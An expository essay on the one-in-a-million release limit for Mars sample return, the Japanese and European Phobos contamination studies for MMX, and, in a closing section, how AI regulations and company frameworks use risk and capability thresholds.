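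Rummel had chosen a particle because engineers can design a barrier against an object of known size and check the design from a distance. A gas-tight seal would have been harder to build and monitor. The study group agreed, adding that sensors are often less reliable than the process they monitor, and that there is almost no time to tell a leak from a faulty sensor while a capsule is falling through the atmosphere.

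### How small a particle could carry life

The European Science Foundation's report gives two origins for the 0.2 µm figure. The foreword traces it to a 1999 workshop, which put the lower size limit for known life at 0.25 ± 0.05 µm. A later chapter says Rummel took it from laboratory practice, in which a liquid counted as sterile if it had passed through a filter that stopped particles of that size. The second account is more specific and probably right, and the workshop supported the figure in the same year.

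The workshop had reasoned from the size of the molecules a cell needs: DNA, proteins and the machinery that makes proteins. A sphere 0.05 µm across would have space for only about eight genes. The 2012 group repeated the calculation for a cell with 250 genes, which could live only with help from its neighbours, and got a diameter of 0.136 µm, assuming half the cell was water. A cell that built itself from carbon dioxide would need about 750 genes and be somewhat larger.

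By 2012, however, microbiologists had found living things smaller than the old limit. Some bacteria from a 120,000-year-old Greenland ice core had passed through a 0.1 µm filter and then grown.

| Entity | Size |
|---|---|
| *Pelagibacter ubique*, a free-living ocean bacterium | 0.12–0.2 µm wide, 0.37–0.84 µm long |
| *Mycoplasma*, among the smallest bacteria of any kind | 0.1–0.2 µm |
| Gene transfer agents | 0.03–0.08 µm |
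| Porcine circovirus type 2, the smallest known virus | 0.017 µm |

Gene transfer agents are virus-like particles that carry random pieces of one microbe's DNA into another. The group included both these particles and viruses because every branch of life on Earth seems to have viruses, and Earth-like life on Mars probably would too.

Its new requirement was that the probability of releasing a particle of 0.01 µm or larger be below one in a million. A 0.01 µm particle is smaller than any known virus. If engineers could not achieve this, releasing a particle of up to 0.05 µm might be tolerable, provided independent experts agreed that this was the smallest size achievable at reasonable cost. The group chose 0.05 µm because it is half the width of the smallest known microbe. Releasing anything larger was unacceptable "under any circumstance".

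New knowledge of cells accounts for a fourfold cut, from 0.2 to 0.05 µm. The further fivefold cut, to 0.01 µm (a few dozen atoms across), comes from considering viruses and gene transfer agents, whose risk the group itself called almost negligible. A virus cannot reproduce alone, so a Martian one would have to be able to use an Earth cell or arrive with a live Martian host. The 1997 committee had considered an extraterrestrial source of viruses extremely unlikely for this reason. The strictest part of the requirement therefore guards against the least likely hazard, which is defensible only while it adds little to the cost.

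The ban on larger particles is also hard to reconcile with the one-in-a-million limit, which allows for a small chance that a container will break. No engineer can guarantee that one never will, so the ban makes more sense as a design rule that nobody may plan for a leak of that size.

The limit is also the same whether one grain escapes or a capsule bursts and scatters the whole collection. The group tried to address this by asking missions to minimize both the probability of a release and the amount released, using the best techniques available at reasonable cost.

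### Why one in a million

According to the European Science Foundation, Rummel had two reasons for using a probability of one in a million. The public and governments already accepted it in other fields, and it was strict enough to show early how containment would affect design and cost. NASA needed to know those effects before deciding whether a sample was worth the risk.

The study group looked for a better justification in other regulations. It found the same number attached to very different events.

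| Field | What the one-in-a-million limit covers |
|---|---|
| Food from animals given carcinogens, United States | One person's risk of cancer over a lifetime |
| General safety guidance, United Kingdom | One person's risk of death in a year |
| Surgical instruments and injected drugs | A live microbe on a sterilized item |
| Future nuclear reactors | A large release of radioactivity, per reactor per year |

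The group traced the one-in-a-million figure to a 1973 American notice on risks small enough to count as "essentially zero", which regulators had apparently adopted without consulting many experts. It conceded that a justification for the figure was almost impossible to find. American guidance on sterilizing medical equipment calls its one-in-a-million standard "strictly arbitrary". Aviation is a partial exception, because European regulators started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and required new aircraft systems to do better.

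The group nevertheless kept the number as the accepted mark of excellence in managing risk. That makes it familiar to the public, but most of the precedents limit each person's risk. If a chemical gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, it will cause about 300 cases. A release of Martian material would be a single event that might harm nobody or a great many people at once.

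The precedents can still support the limit when it is judged by individual risk. Even if a release were certain to kill everyone, a one-in-a-million chance of release would add only one in a million to each person's risk of death, which equals the annual threshold in British guidance. But regulators apply stricter standards to accidents that kill many people at once. The British objective for nuclear accidents that kill 100 people or more is one in ten million per year. Whether one in a million is strict enough for a Martian particle therefore depends on how likely a release is to do any harm.

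The group also explained why it did not demand proof of safety. It compared four versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. The strictest version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. Nobody can show that for an unexamined sample, so adopting this version would have meant cancelling the mission. The group chose the version that requires the best available technology, with the numerical limit as a minimum standard.

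### What the rules require now

COSPAR's 2026 guidelines for restricted Earth return, the class of mission whose samples must stay contained until sterilized or shown to be safe, include neither a release probability nor a particle size. They require a mission to:

- contain all unsterilized samples and hardware that touched Mars, and avoid any destructive impact on return
- "break the chain of contact", so that no loose Martian material reaches Earth or the Moon
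- test the samples for life and biological hazards, or sterilize them, before distributing any portion
- abandon the samples if containment seems to have failed and sterilization is impossible

The Moon is on the list because COSPAR wants people to travel freely between it and Earth.

NASA's 2022 standard defines "robust containment" as a design strategy of redundant and dissimilar barriers, from collection on Mars to a laboratory on Earth, that is not very sensitive to operating errors, harsh conditions or plausible accidents. *NPR 8715.24*, the NASA directive that assigns responsibilities for planetary protection, states the purpose as preventing harmful consequences for people and the environment.

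Among the current rules discussed here, ESA's policy sets a limit of one in a million, which Stoll described as covering 100 years. Reviewers have also applied the figure to samples from Phobos, a moon of Mars.

### From a release to harm

For a sample to do damage, several things would have to happen in turn:

P(harm) = P(release) × P(living organism present, given release) × P(establishment, given both) × P(damage, given all three)

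| Step | What it means | What anyone has estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Unsterilized material escapes | Engineers can calculate it, and the limit is one in a million |
| Living organism present | The escaped material contains something alive | "Low", with no number |
| Establishment | The organism survives and multiplies on Earth | Lower still, with no number |
| Damage | It causes disease or disrupts an ecosystem | "Low", with no number |

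The limit applies only to the top row. The European Science Foundation said this explicitly and described the limit as a reduction factor on a risk of unknown size. If the other three probabilities were 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, a mission that just met the limit would have a one-in-ten-trillion chance of causing harm. Those three probabilities are invented, and any of them could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

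The last two are probably small. The 1997 committee pointed out that very few microbes on Earth cause disease, even among those that feed on organic matter as human pathogens do. An infectious agent has to get past defences that its hosts evolved against such agents, and nothing on Mars would have selected for that ability. A Martian microbe would also have to compete with microbes already well adapted to their surroundings, which is why laboratory strains bred to break down a pollutant usually fail outdoors. The European group added that oxygen would poison an organism without protection against it, and that a microbe from a planet rarely warmer than 20 °C would have to grow at body temperature to infect a person.

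The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had defended the Mars standard with Sagan in 1967, was less reassured. He agreed in 1999 that a Martian parasite would not be adapted to hosts on Earth, but said that human immune systems would be equally unprepared for it. He called this "a conceptual impasse". The 2009 committee also noted that some bacteria from deep-sea hot springs are close relatives of human pathogens, so rather little evolution may separate a harmless microbe from a dangerous one.

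Human biology gives less reason to dismiss damage to ecosystems. The European group listed past disasters that began with an introduced organism, such as the release of the myxoma virus on one French estate in 1952, which killed 90 percent of the country's wild rabbits within two years. This case shows how far damage can spread from one place, but it is little evidence about organisms from Mars, because the myxoma virus already infected rabbits.

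The group also reported simulations for a high-security laboratory in Boston. They started with one infected person entering the community unnoticed.

| Pathogen | At least one further infection | At least 100 further infections |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 62% | 28% |
| SARS coronavirus | 38% | 8.8% |
| Ebola virus | 62% | 0.03% |
| Plague bacterium | 57% | below 0.001% |

The chance of a large outbreak varied by a factor of more than 20,000 between organisms that doctors could already recognize. The modellers would have had no incubation period, transmission rate or death rate to use for an unknown organism. The group concluded that modelling the consequences of a Martian release was impossible, so it limited the release instead.

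### From Mars orbit to the laboratory

In the plan that NASA and ESA developed, a rocket would lift a container of sample tubes from Mars into orbit. An orbiter would catch the container, seal it inside further layers and carry it to Earth in a capsule. Capturing and sealing the container in space would break the chain of contact, because the orbiter never touches the planet, but the container would arrive with dust from the surface on it.

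No instrument could inspect every surface for particles a hundredth of a micrometre wide, so the European Science Foundation expected indirect evidence. Engineers could keep dust off the outer surfaces, sterilize them before arrival, or show that the heat of re-entry would sterilize them. Whichever they chose, they would also show that nothing leaked out afterwards. A micrometeoroid might still puncture the container on the way from Mars, and the group thought sensors could detect a hit on the spacecraft more reliably than a leak.

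Combining a seal with a sensor lowers the calculated risk of a leak going undetected. If the seal fails once in 1,000 missions and the sensor misses one failure in 100, that risk is one in 100,000, provided that whatever broke the seal did not also break the sensor. The operators must also be willing to act on a warning. If the sensor gives a false alarm on 1 percent of missions, they will abandon good samples far more often than they catch a real leak, which helps explain why the 2009 committee preferred extra seals.

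The capsule is the part with the most relevant history. Robotic spacecraft have brought material back from beyond Earth orbit ten times, and one capsule broke open. NASA's Genesis capsule, carrying particles of the solar wind, hit the Utah desert at about 310 km/h in 2004 because its parachutes never opened. The switches that should have triggered them were upside down in the design, and testing had not caught the error. One failure in ten is not an estimate for a new capsule, but it is far higher than one in a million. NASA's planned Mars capsule would have had no parachute. Engineers designed it to survive hitting the ground at full falling speed, so it could not have been destroyed by a parachute failure as Genesis was.

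Drop tests can show that such a capsule works, but showing with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit would take about three million successful drops in a row. Engineers instead test the materials and parts, estimate how often each could fail and combine the results in a model. As with Viking, each route to a release gets a share of the limit. If five routes had equal shares, each would be allowed a one in five million chance of releasing a particle.

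In December 2025, Brian Clement, a planetary protection engineer for the programme at JPL, presented its latest method for showing that the return would be safe enough. The method covered the journey from containment to landing. The title of Clement (2025), *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance*, suggests a safety case, a structured argument in which engineers give evidence for each claim. Such an argument can include both a failure probability and evidence that a single number leaves out, such as why reviewers trust the model.

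The European group thought a release would most likely result from human error or a deliberate act once the material was in a laboratory, although its task did not include human factors. It recommended handling the samples like the most dangerous known pathogens, in laboratories at the highest level of biological containment. The 2009 committee found that such laboratories often take several years longer than the planned two years to become fully operational, and wanted the receiving facility to be ready at least two years before the samples arrived.

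The longer the samples are stored, the lower the yearly chance of a release must be to meet the limit. If ESA's 100-year limit applies to the laboratory as well as the flight, that chance must average less than one in 100 million per year. This is a hundred times stricter than the target for a large radioactive release from a future reactor, and the laboratory would have to meet it over a century of staff changes, repairs and shipments.

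### Declaring the samples safe

Scientists will eventually want to study the samples in ordinary laboratories. NASA's standard first requires a sample safety assessment, which must show "to a specified degree of assurance" that the material is free of anything harmful. Testing uses up material, so only some of it will be tested, and the assurance will have to be statistical.

The 2009 committee warned that life and its traces are unevenly spread through rock at microscopic scales, so tests on a portion of the sample can easily miss them. Suppose scientists test a random 5 percent of the material, and their tests always detect any life in that portion.

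| Separate pockets of life in the samples | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 270 | 1 in a million |

Negative tests are thus strong evidence against abundant life but almost no evidence against a single dormant colony. Testing the spots most likely to hold life, such as cracks and clays, should work better than random sampling. The committee recommended first mapping the samples with nondestructive methods. Many of the instruments would not fit in the receiving facility, so technicians would have to move unsterilized samples to other laboratories in sealed containers, and each trip would add a chance of release.

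What a negative result means also depends on how likely life was beforehand. Suppose that the samples have a 1 percent chance of containing life and the tests have a 5 percent chance of missing it. After a clean result, the chance that life is present is

(0.01 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Under the same assumptions, a mission that just meets the release limit has at most a one-in-100-million chance of accidentally letting life out. A mistaken declaration of safety would be some 50,000 times likelier to do so. The comparison uses invented inputs, but the gap is so large that a strict limit on accidental release achieves little if the standard for deliberate release is much weaker.

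If 1 percent of lifeless collections wrongly test positive for life, a positive result in this example is about as likely to be false as true. The samples would then stay in containment while scientists argued over whether they had found Martian life or contamination from Earth.

COSPAR has become cautious about routine hazard testing. According to its policy, there may be no credible universal test for biological hazards until scientists have looked for evidence of life in the samples, and they could design better tests once they knew what they had found. Under the framework the policy cites, published by Kminek and colleagues in 2022, scientists start by assuming that the samples contain life and then judge whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn that assumption.

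Sterilizing the material would avoid the sampling problem but would damage some of what scientists want to study. It would also leave some uncertainty, because laboratories confirm sterility by showing that Earth microbes no longer grow. The European Science Foundation warned that this test might not work for life with a different chemistry, though it expected that a treatment harsh enough to break the bonds between atoms would kill anything.

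### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A calculated probability of one in a million is conditional on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that for very small risks this condition can matter more than the result. They were writing mainly about the safety of particle colliders, but the argument applies to any analysis of a rare disaster. The total probability of a release is

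P(release) = P(release | sound) × P(sound) + P(release | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the analysis. Suppose that the calculated chance is one in a million, the analysis has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a release has a 1 percent chance if it does. Then

(0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of error. If engineers improved the container until the calculated chance was one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. To keep the total below one in a million with a calculated chance of half that, they would have to believe that the chance of a serious flaw was below 1 in 20,000.

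Ord and his co-authors distinguished mistakes in the underlying theory, the model and the arithmetic. Their examples include the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted because physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Sample return has had similar mistakes. Genesis crashed because its design put switches in upside down, an error that a reliability model would miss if it assumed they were the right way up. The 0.2 µm threshold was a mistake of theory. A container certified in 1999 could have met its limit and still let through the smallest bacteria that microbiologists had found by 2012.

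The argument shows that a reported figure far below the chance of human error is a poor guide to the actual risk, and that another careful review is more useful than an extra decimal place. It does not show that the true risk is 11 in a million. Both of the added numbers are guesses, and the 1 percent is especially uncertain. Many flaws would leave the container intact or make the original estimate too high.

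A good way to guard against possible error is to use several barriers that do not depend on the same analysis. Suppose each of three barriers has a calculated failure chance of 1 in 1,000, each separate analysis has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and a barrier with a flawed analysis fails 10 percent of the time. Each barrier then fails with a probability of about 0.002, twice the calculated value. All three fail together about 8 times in a billion, which is eight times the calculated value but still far below one in a million.

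This works only if the errors are independent. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all three teams have made the same mistake, and a 1 percent chance of release when they have, the total chance of release is back above 10 in a million. Three identical seals from one supplier could share a flaw in this way. NASA requires barriers to be dissimilar as well as redundant, which addresses this problem and may protect Earth more than the choice between a limit of one in a million and one in ten million.

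### The rocks that arrive without a spacecraft

Another reply, which doesn't depend on engineering, is that rocks knocked off Mars by asteroid impacts already land on Earth. The National Academies estimated that about 500 meteorites heavier than half a kilogram fall each year, of which perhaps five come from Mars. The estimate is rough because only three of the 210 meteorites that people saw fall in densely populated regions between 1815 and 1960 were Martian. At least 2.5 kg of Martian rock therefore reaches Earth each year, several times what a sample mission would carry, and nobody has traced any harm to it.

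Some microbes could survive the journey from Mars to Earth inside a meteorite. Entering the atmosphere heats only the outer few millimetres of the rock, and several Martian meteorites show little damage from being ejected from the planet. Most spend hundreds of thousands or millions of years in space, but an estimated 0.01 percent of the ejected material reaches Earth within a century. By one estimate, even *E. coli* could survive the natural radioactivity of the surrounding rock for 6 million years.

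The meteorite record only weakly limits the estimated danger per rock. If 5,000 Martian meteorites have fallen in the past thousand years and none did harm that people would have noticed, the chance of such harm is below about 6 in 10,000 per meteorite, at 95 percent confidence. Extending the record to a million years would lower the bound to 6 in 10 million, but nobody could now recognize an epidemic among ancient microbes or connect an extinction to one small rock.

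The 2009 committee rejected the conclusion that samples need no containment. A spacecraft would carry them to Earth, sheltered, in less than a year, so an organism would be much more likely to arrive alive than in a meteorite. Mission scientists also choose rocks for their chance of preserving life, including soft sediments that might not survive an impact. The meteorites make a catastrophe from ordinary Martian rock less plausible, and this would hold even if the engineers' model of the container were wrong. They are much weaker evidence about a sample from the most habitable place a rover could find.

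### Where the missions stand

NASA's Perseverance rover has been filling sample tubes on Mars since 2021. When NASA published *The Safety of Mars Sample Return* in 2022, it expected to bring the samples back with ESA in the early 2030s. The estimated cost later rose as high as $11 billion, and the return date slipped to 2040. In January 2026, Congress declined to fund the existing programme but provided money for related Mars technology. ESA, which had been building the orbiter to carry the samples home, began planning in late 2025 to use it for a different Mars mission.

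China may therefore be the first to return samples from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch around 2028 and bring back at least 500 grams around 2031. Chinese planners have said they will follow COSPAR's policy, and specialists from China's space agency and spacecraft industry sit on the panel that endorsed the 2026 version.

China's commitment to follow COSPAR's rules means that Tianwen-3 must meet the spore limits for a life-detection lander on the outbound trip. COSPAR's rules for the return trip include neither a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of releasing a particle nor a particle size, so the commitment does not bind China to either.

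## Samples from the Martian moons: a numerical limit that decides a mission's rules

Asteroid impacts on Mars can throw rock fast enough to reach the planet's two small moons, Phobos and Deimos. If Mars has microbes, some may have travelled with the rock, and a spacecraft that collects soil from Phobos could bring them to Earth. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) had to address this possibility for Martian Moons eXploration (MMX), a mission to bring back at least 10 grams of soil from Phobos.

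The test applied the one-in-a-million limit for Martian samples to a different event. The limit for rock from Mars is on the probability that a particle escapes its container, while the limit for Phobos is on the probability that the sample contains an unsterilized Martian particle, which in practice means a live microbe. If that probability was below the limit, MMX would be an unrestricted return and scientists could open the capsule in an ordinary laboratory; if it was above, JAXA would have to follow the containment rules for restricted Earth return. The two uses of the limit are consistent because, under either classification, the chance of living Martian material getting loose should be at most one in a million.

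### The Japanese calculation

The calculation starts with the number of microbes in Martian soil, which nobody knows. Fujita, Kurosawa and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return*, instead used counts from the Atacama Desert in Chile and the frozen valleys of Antarctica. They took 100 million cells per kilogram as the worst case and about 30 million as the central value.

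They checked this against an estimate of how many microbes could live on the chemical energy in the Martian air without noticeably changing its composition. Spread evenly through the top 200 metres of the crust, those microbes would number about 40 million cells per kilogram. The agreement depends on the chosen depth, because the same microbes confined to the top 2 metres would be a hundred times more concentrated. Fujita and his co-authors conceded that the baseline was "of political nature rather than of scientific".

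In a second paper under the same title, Kurosawa, Genda and colleagues (2019) studied the transfer of microbes to Phobos. They focused on Zunil, a 10 km wide crater that formed between 100,000 and a million years ago. Older large craters hardly matter, because radiation would have killed any microbes those impacts ejected. The values below assume the youngest age for Zunil and the worst-case soil.

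| Step | Value for Phobos |
|---|---|
| Microbes in Martian soil | 100 million per kg |
| Fraction that survives ejection from Mars | 0.1 |
| Fraction that survives the flight through the Martian air | 1 |
| Rock from Zunil that hits Phobos | 2 million kg |
| Fraction that survives hitting Phobos | 0.000029 |
| Live microbes in the soil of the new craters | 0.0031 per kg |
| Share of Phobos's surface that these craters cover | 3.4% |
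| Fraction in the top 10 cm that survives 100,000 years of radiation | 0.14 |
| Sample | 30 g |

The value of 0.1 for ejection is a compromise. Simulations suggested that rock leaving fast enough to reach Phobos would heat above 1,000 K, which would kill far more than 90 percent of the microbes, but some Martian meteorites show no sign of such heating.

On Phobos, each rock would shatter and dig a crater about 10 metres wide. About 22 percent of its fragments would stay there, mixed into roughly a metre of soil. The rest would escape into orbit around Mars and settle back over the whole moon in a layer less than 0.1 mm thick, where radiation would kill nearly everything within 2,000 years. The risk therefore comes almost entirely from drilling into one of the craters by chance:

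0.0031 × 0.034 × 0.14 × 0.03 = 4.4 × 10^(−7)

or a little under half the limit. A 100-gram sample from the same depth would exceed it, at 1.5 in a million.

Kurosawa and colleagues then repeated the calculation 100,000 times, drawing the soil density, the mass of rock and the survival of impact from ranges of possible values. The results ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 100,000. The most likely result was one in 100 million, and 99 percent of the runs for a 30-gram sample met the limit. They emphasized the most likely value, but the average is the one to compare with the limit. For 30 grams from the top 10 cm, the average was 7.9 in 100 million, about eight times the most likely value but still less than a tenth of the limit.

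### The European tests

ESA had commissioned a separate study, which included laboratory tests on three bacteria and a virus. One bacterium was *Deinococcus radiodurans*, the radiation-resistant species that had dominated the Europa calculation of 2000. The virus, MS2, which infects bacteria, resisted radiation best. Summers (2018), in *Evaluation of the level of assurance that no unsterilized Martian material*, also modelled an imaginary "Super Bug" combining the toughest traits of all four.

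For the impact tests, the team packed microbes into a hole in the back of a 3 mm wide basalt cylinder and fired the cylinder from a gas gun into imitation Phobos soil. Survival at any one speed varied by many orders of magnitude. The shots reached 1.8 km/s, although the study required speeds up to 4.5 km/s. In separate heating tests, fewer than 1 percent of microbes survived above 300 °C.

To test the effect of radiation, the team dried microbes onto aluminium slides, froze them to about −80 °C and exposed them to gamma rays at doses up to 5 Mrad. It then calculated how long radiation on the moons would take to cut a population to 37 percent of its original size. For MS2 this was about 71 years at the surface and 136,000 years under a metre of soil. Microbial survival therefore depends heavily on the depth at which a rock's fragments come to rest.

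Summers used three densities for Martian life, all taken from the Atacama. They range from 100,000 to 10 billion microbes per kilogram and include only microbes that form colonies in a laboratory. A 100-gram sample could meet the limit at the lowest density but would fail under almost all conditions at the highest.

The team published its final result as *The transfer of unsterilized material from Mars to Phobos* (2019). MMX's planned sample of about 10 grams would comply only if Martian soil contained fewer than 16,000 colony-forming microbes per kilogram. The Atacama survey that Summers used could not detect fewer than about 100,000 per kilogram, so soil in which biologists had found no life might still contain about six times the limit.

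### Why the answers differed

| Input | European study | Japanese study |
|---|---|---|
| Martian rock reaching Phobos | 1.6 million kg over 10 million years | 2 million kg from Zunil alone |
| Microbes that survive hitting Phobos | About 10% | 0.003% |
| Rock that stays where it first lands | 78% | 22% |
| When the rock arrived | Possibly within the past century | 100,000 years ago or earlier |

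The densities of life look further apart than they are, because the Japanese team counted cells and the European team counted colonies. Fujita and colleagues estimate that there are 10 to 1,000 cells for each one that forms a colony. On that basis, their worst case is 6 to 600 times the European maximum for MMX.

The survival of impact matters most. Both teams used the results from the same gas gun, but the Japanese team calculated that most rocks hit Phobos faster than the gun could test. It fitted a curve to the data and extended it:

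fraction surviving = exp(−9.5 × 10^(−6) × V^1.8)

where V is the speed in metres per second. The curve gives about 9 percent survival at 1 km/s, one in 4,000 at 2 km/s and one in 30 million at 3 km/s. Kurosawa and colleagues chose the exponent of 1.8 partly on physical grounds. The best statistical fit was 4.3, which would have predicted even fewer survivors at high speed, so their choice was cautious. Even so, the European survival rate of 10 percent would raise their average result from 7.9 in 100 million to about 3 in 10,000, some 270 times the limit. Whether MMX complied thus depended on a curve beyond the range of the experiments.

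The teams also disagreed about what the limit meant. Summers pointed out that the requirement did not specify which quantity had to be below 10^(−6). His first model averaged the arrival of Martian rock over 10 million years and estimated how many live microbes a typical sample would contain. His second treated each large impact as a separate event. A crater as large as Zunil forms about once in a million years, so there is a one-in-10,000 chance that one formed in the past century, too recently for radiation to have sterilized even the surface of Phobos. Summers argued that the limit should apply to the chance of such an impact. Phobos would then fail unless scientists could show, with 99.9999 percent confidence, that every large crater was old.

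This reading is stricter than the requirement as written, which limits the chance that the sample contains something alive. That chance is the probability of a recent impact multiplied by the probability that the sample would then include a live microbe. Summers thought the second probability was close to 1. Kurosawa and colleagues calculated it as about one in 5,000 for an unrecognized crater 100 years old and a sample covering 3 square centimetres, which makes the overall chance 2 in 100 million. With 10 percent survival on impact, the overall chance would be about 3 in a million. Most of the disagreement again comes from the gas-gun data, so the ambiguity matters less than it first appears.

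### The 2019 review and the meteorite comparison

NASA and ESA asked for an outside opinion in 2016, and the US National Academies and the European Science Foundation formed a joint committee. The National Academies' *Planetary Protection Classification of Sample Return Missions from the Martian Moons* (2019) records that neither team told the committee MMX met the limit. The European team first recommended an unrestricted return, then switched to a restricted one after studying individual craters. The Japanese team said its inputs were too uncertain to show whether the probability was above or below one in a million, though it later published a more confident result.

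The committee found faults in both studies. Hot gas in the gun might have killed microbes before they hit anything, and the aluminium slides might have increased the radiation damage. Both errors would make microbes look easier to kill than they are, and both would also affect the Japanese study, which reused the data. The committee called extrapolation from the impact tests "ill-advised". It also could not explain why the Japanese team's 2018 report had about 30 times as much Martian rock reaching Phobos as the European study. But the committee thought astronomers were highly unlikely to have missed a large young crater, which weakened the European case for restriction.

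Comparing the two studies showed which inputs controlled the answer. A single study would have produced one probability, with little sign that another competent team's estimate might differ by a factor of thousands. However, the two studies were only partly independent, so agreement between them would have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

The committee recommended an unrestricted return without calculating its own probability. It relied on the two studies' general finding that much sterilization occurs on the way, and on two further arguments. One was that neither team had considered drying. Phobos's surface repeatedly warms above freezing in a vacuum, which kills even the most radiation-resistant microbes within months. *Biocidal conditions in low Mars orbit can inactivate bioburden* (2026) similarly concluded that sunlight, vacuum and heat can kill microbes on spacecraft surfaces and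 dust within a few Martian days. But the committee noted that the temperature swings have little effect below 2 cm, and MMX is designed to sample deeper than that, so drying does little to reduce the risk from the buried microbes that dominated the Japanese calculation.

The other argument, which JAXA's team had proposed, was much stronger. Rock from Mars already lands on Earth without containment, so the committee compared the microbes MMX might bring with those that meteorites from the Zunil impact had delivered over a million years.

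| | 100 g sample from Phobos | Meteorites from Zunil |
|---|---|---|
| Martian material | 0.00001 kg | 100 million kg |
| Microbes that survive the journey | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The sample contains a ten-trillionth as much Martian material, and its microbes are 100,000 times less likely to be alive. Multiplying the two ratios gives

10^(−13) × 10^(−5) = 10^(−18)

so for every live microbe in the sample, meteorites would have delivered a billion billion. Meteorites have the advantage because some reach Earth soon after the impact, before radiation kills their microbes, whereas anything now on Phobos has been there since the impact.

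This comparison does not depend on the density of life on Mars, which neither team could estimate. If Martian soil has a thousand times as many microbes as the teams assumed, both the sample and the meteorites carry a thousand times as many, so the ratio stays the same. The disputed impact tests also have little effect on it. The committee assumed that one microbe in 10,000 survives hitting Phobos, but using the European figure of 10 percent would only raise the ratio to 10^(−15).

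Most of those live microbes would have arrived long before modern humans existed. The committee therefore made a second comparison, which found that meteorites had delivered a billion times as many live microbes in the past 50,000 years as the sample would contain. This figure is probably too high, because the committee used the mass that falls in a million years. Correcting for that reduces the factor to about 50 million, or 50,000 with 10 percent survival on Phobos. The estimated rate of about 100 kg of Martian rock a year is also 40 times the minimum in the National Academies' 2009 estimate, but even at that minimum, meteorites would have delivered far more live microbes than the sample would contain.

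As a benchmark for acceptable risk, natural transfer has a clear advantage over the one-in-a-million figure that regulators had borrowed from other fields, because it shows how much a mission would add to a risk that people already live with. It cannot show that the existing risk is small. The evidence for that is that Martian meteorites have done no noticeable harm. The benchmark also works only where nature delivers the same kind of material in larger amounts, so the committee, like its predecessor in 2009, did not extend the argument to samples from Mars itself. An earlier committee had dropped a similar benchmark for the icy moons because natural delivery from Earth was too rare.

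The two tests can also give opposite answers. If Martian soil held as much life as the richest parts of the Atacama, a Phobos sample could exceed the one-in-a-million limit and still add almost nothing to what meteorites bring to Earth. The limit gave both teams a common target and made the choice between two sets of rules depend on evidence. But the committee settled the case mainly by showing that the sample would add a negligible amount, without establishing whether MMX met the limit.

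### An unrestricted return

The committee applied its recommendation to both moons and to samples from depths of up to 10 cm. JAXA has since planned MMX as an unrestricted return. The Open University's *OU team gives go ahead to bring Mars moon pieces to Earth* reports that COSPAR wanted to be confident there was "no risk of contamination" before approving the mission. Neither study had shown that the risk was zero, and a limit of one in a million allows a small risk.

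JAXA originally planned to launch MMX in 2024 and bring the samples back in 2029. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Japan is sending a spacecraft to Mars's moons* gives a later schedule, with launch on an H3 rocket in 2026 and arrival in Mars orbit in 2027. If the mission still takes five years, the samples would reach Earth around 2031, about when China expects Tianwen-3 to return with rock from Mars itself. If MMX misses the 2026 launch window, the next one opens about 26 months later.

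## Numerical risk thresholds for AI

Governments and AI companies are now deciding whether to limit the probability of disasters that nobody has yet observed, as COSPAR did for Mars. Most of their limits so far concern what an AI model can do, and very few are numerical limits on how likely it is to cause harm.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that a company or regulator will accept. For example, a rule might forbid releasing a model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one in 10,000. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into a company's network without human help, at which the developer has to add safeguards or stop.

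Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made an early case for risk thresholds. In principle, they preferred these to thresholds based on a model's abilities, because ability is only one cause of harm. A model that can explain how to make a weapon is more dangerous if many people want to use one. But they thought risk estimates were too unreliable to settle whether a company should release a model. They recommended that companies choose an acceptable risk, model the steps from an ability to the harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. Companies would then mainly test for that ability. Sagan and Coleman had similarly worked back from a tolerable chance of contaminating Mars to an allowed number of microbes.

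Koessler and her co-authors also looked at how other industries set their risk limits. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours. Most regulators seemed to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, as happened with the one-in-a-million limit for Martian particles. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. An AI regulator copying a limit would have to choose among values that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

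Shipping regulators had tried a cost-benefit calculation instead. They took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefits, and applied it to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubted this would work for AI, because the value of a scientific advance may never appear as revenue.

### Rules and frameworks with and without numbers

A full risk threshold needs both a harm and a probability. Current AI rules usually leave out at least one of them.

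| Rule or framework | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | The harm and its probability |
| California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | The acceptable probability |
| EU code of practice | Measurable risk tiers, which each company defines in advance | The acceptable level |
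| OpenAI's framework | Abilities that trigger safeguards, with test scores as indicators | The probability of harm |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" from cyberattacks | The size of the harm and its probability |

The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of how dangerous the model is. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that should be examined more closely. The two state laws define a catastrophe precisely and require companies to reduce the risk of one, but they set no maximum probability. A company that thinks the chance is one in a million and a company that thinks it is one in a hundred could both claim to have reduced the risk enough.

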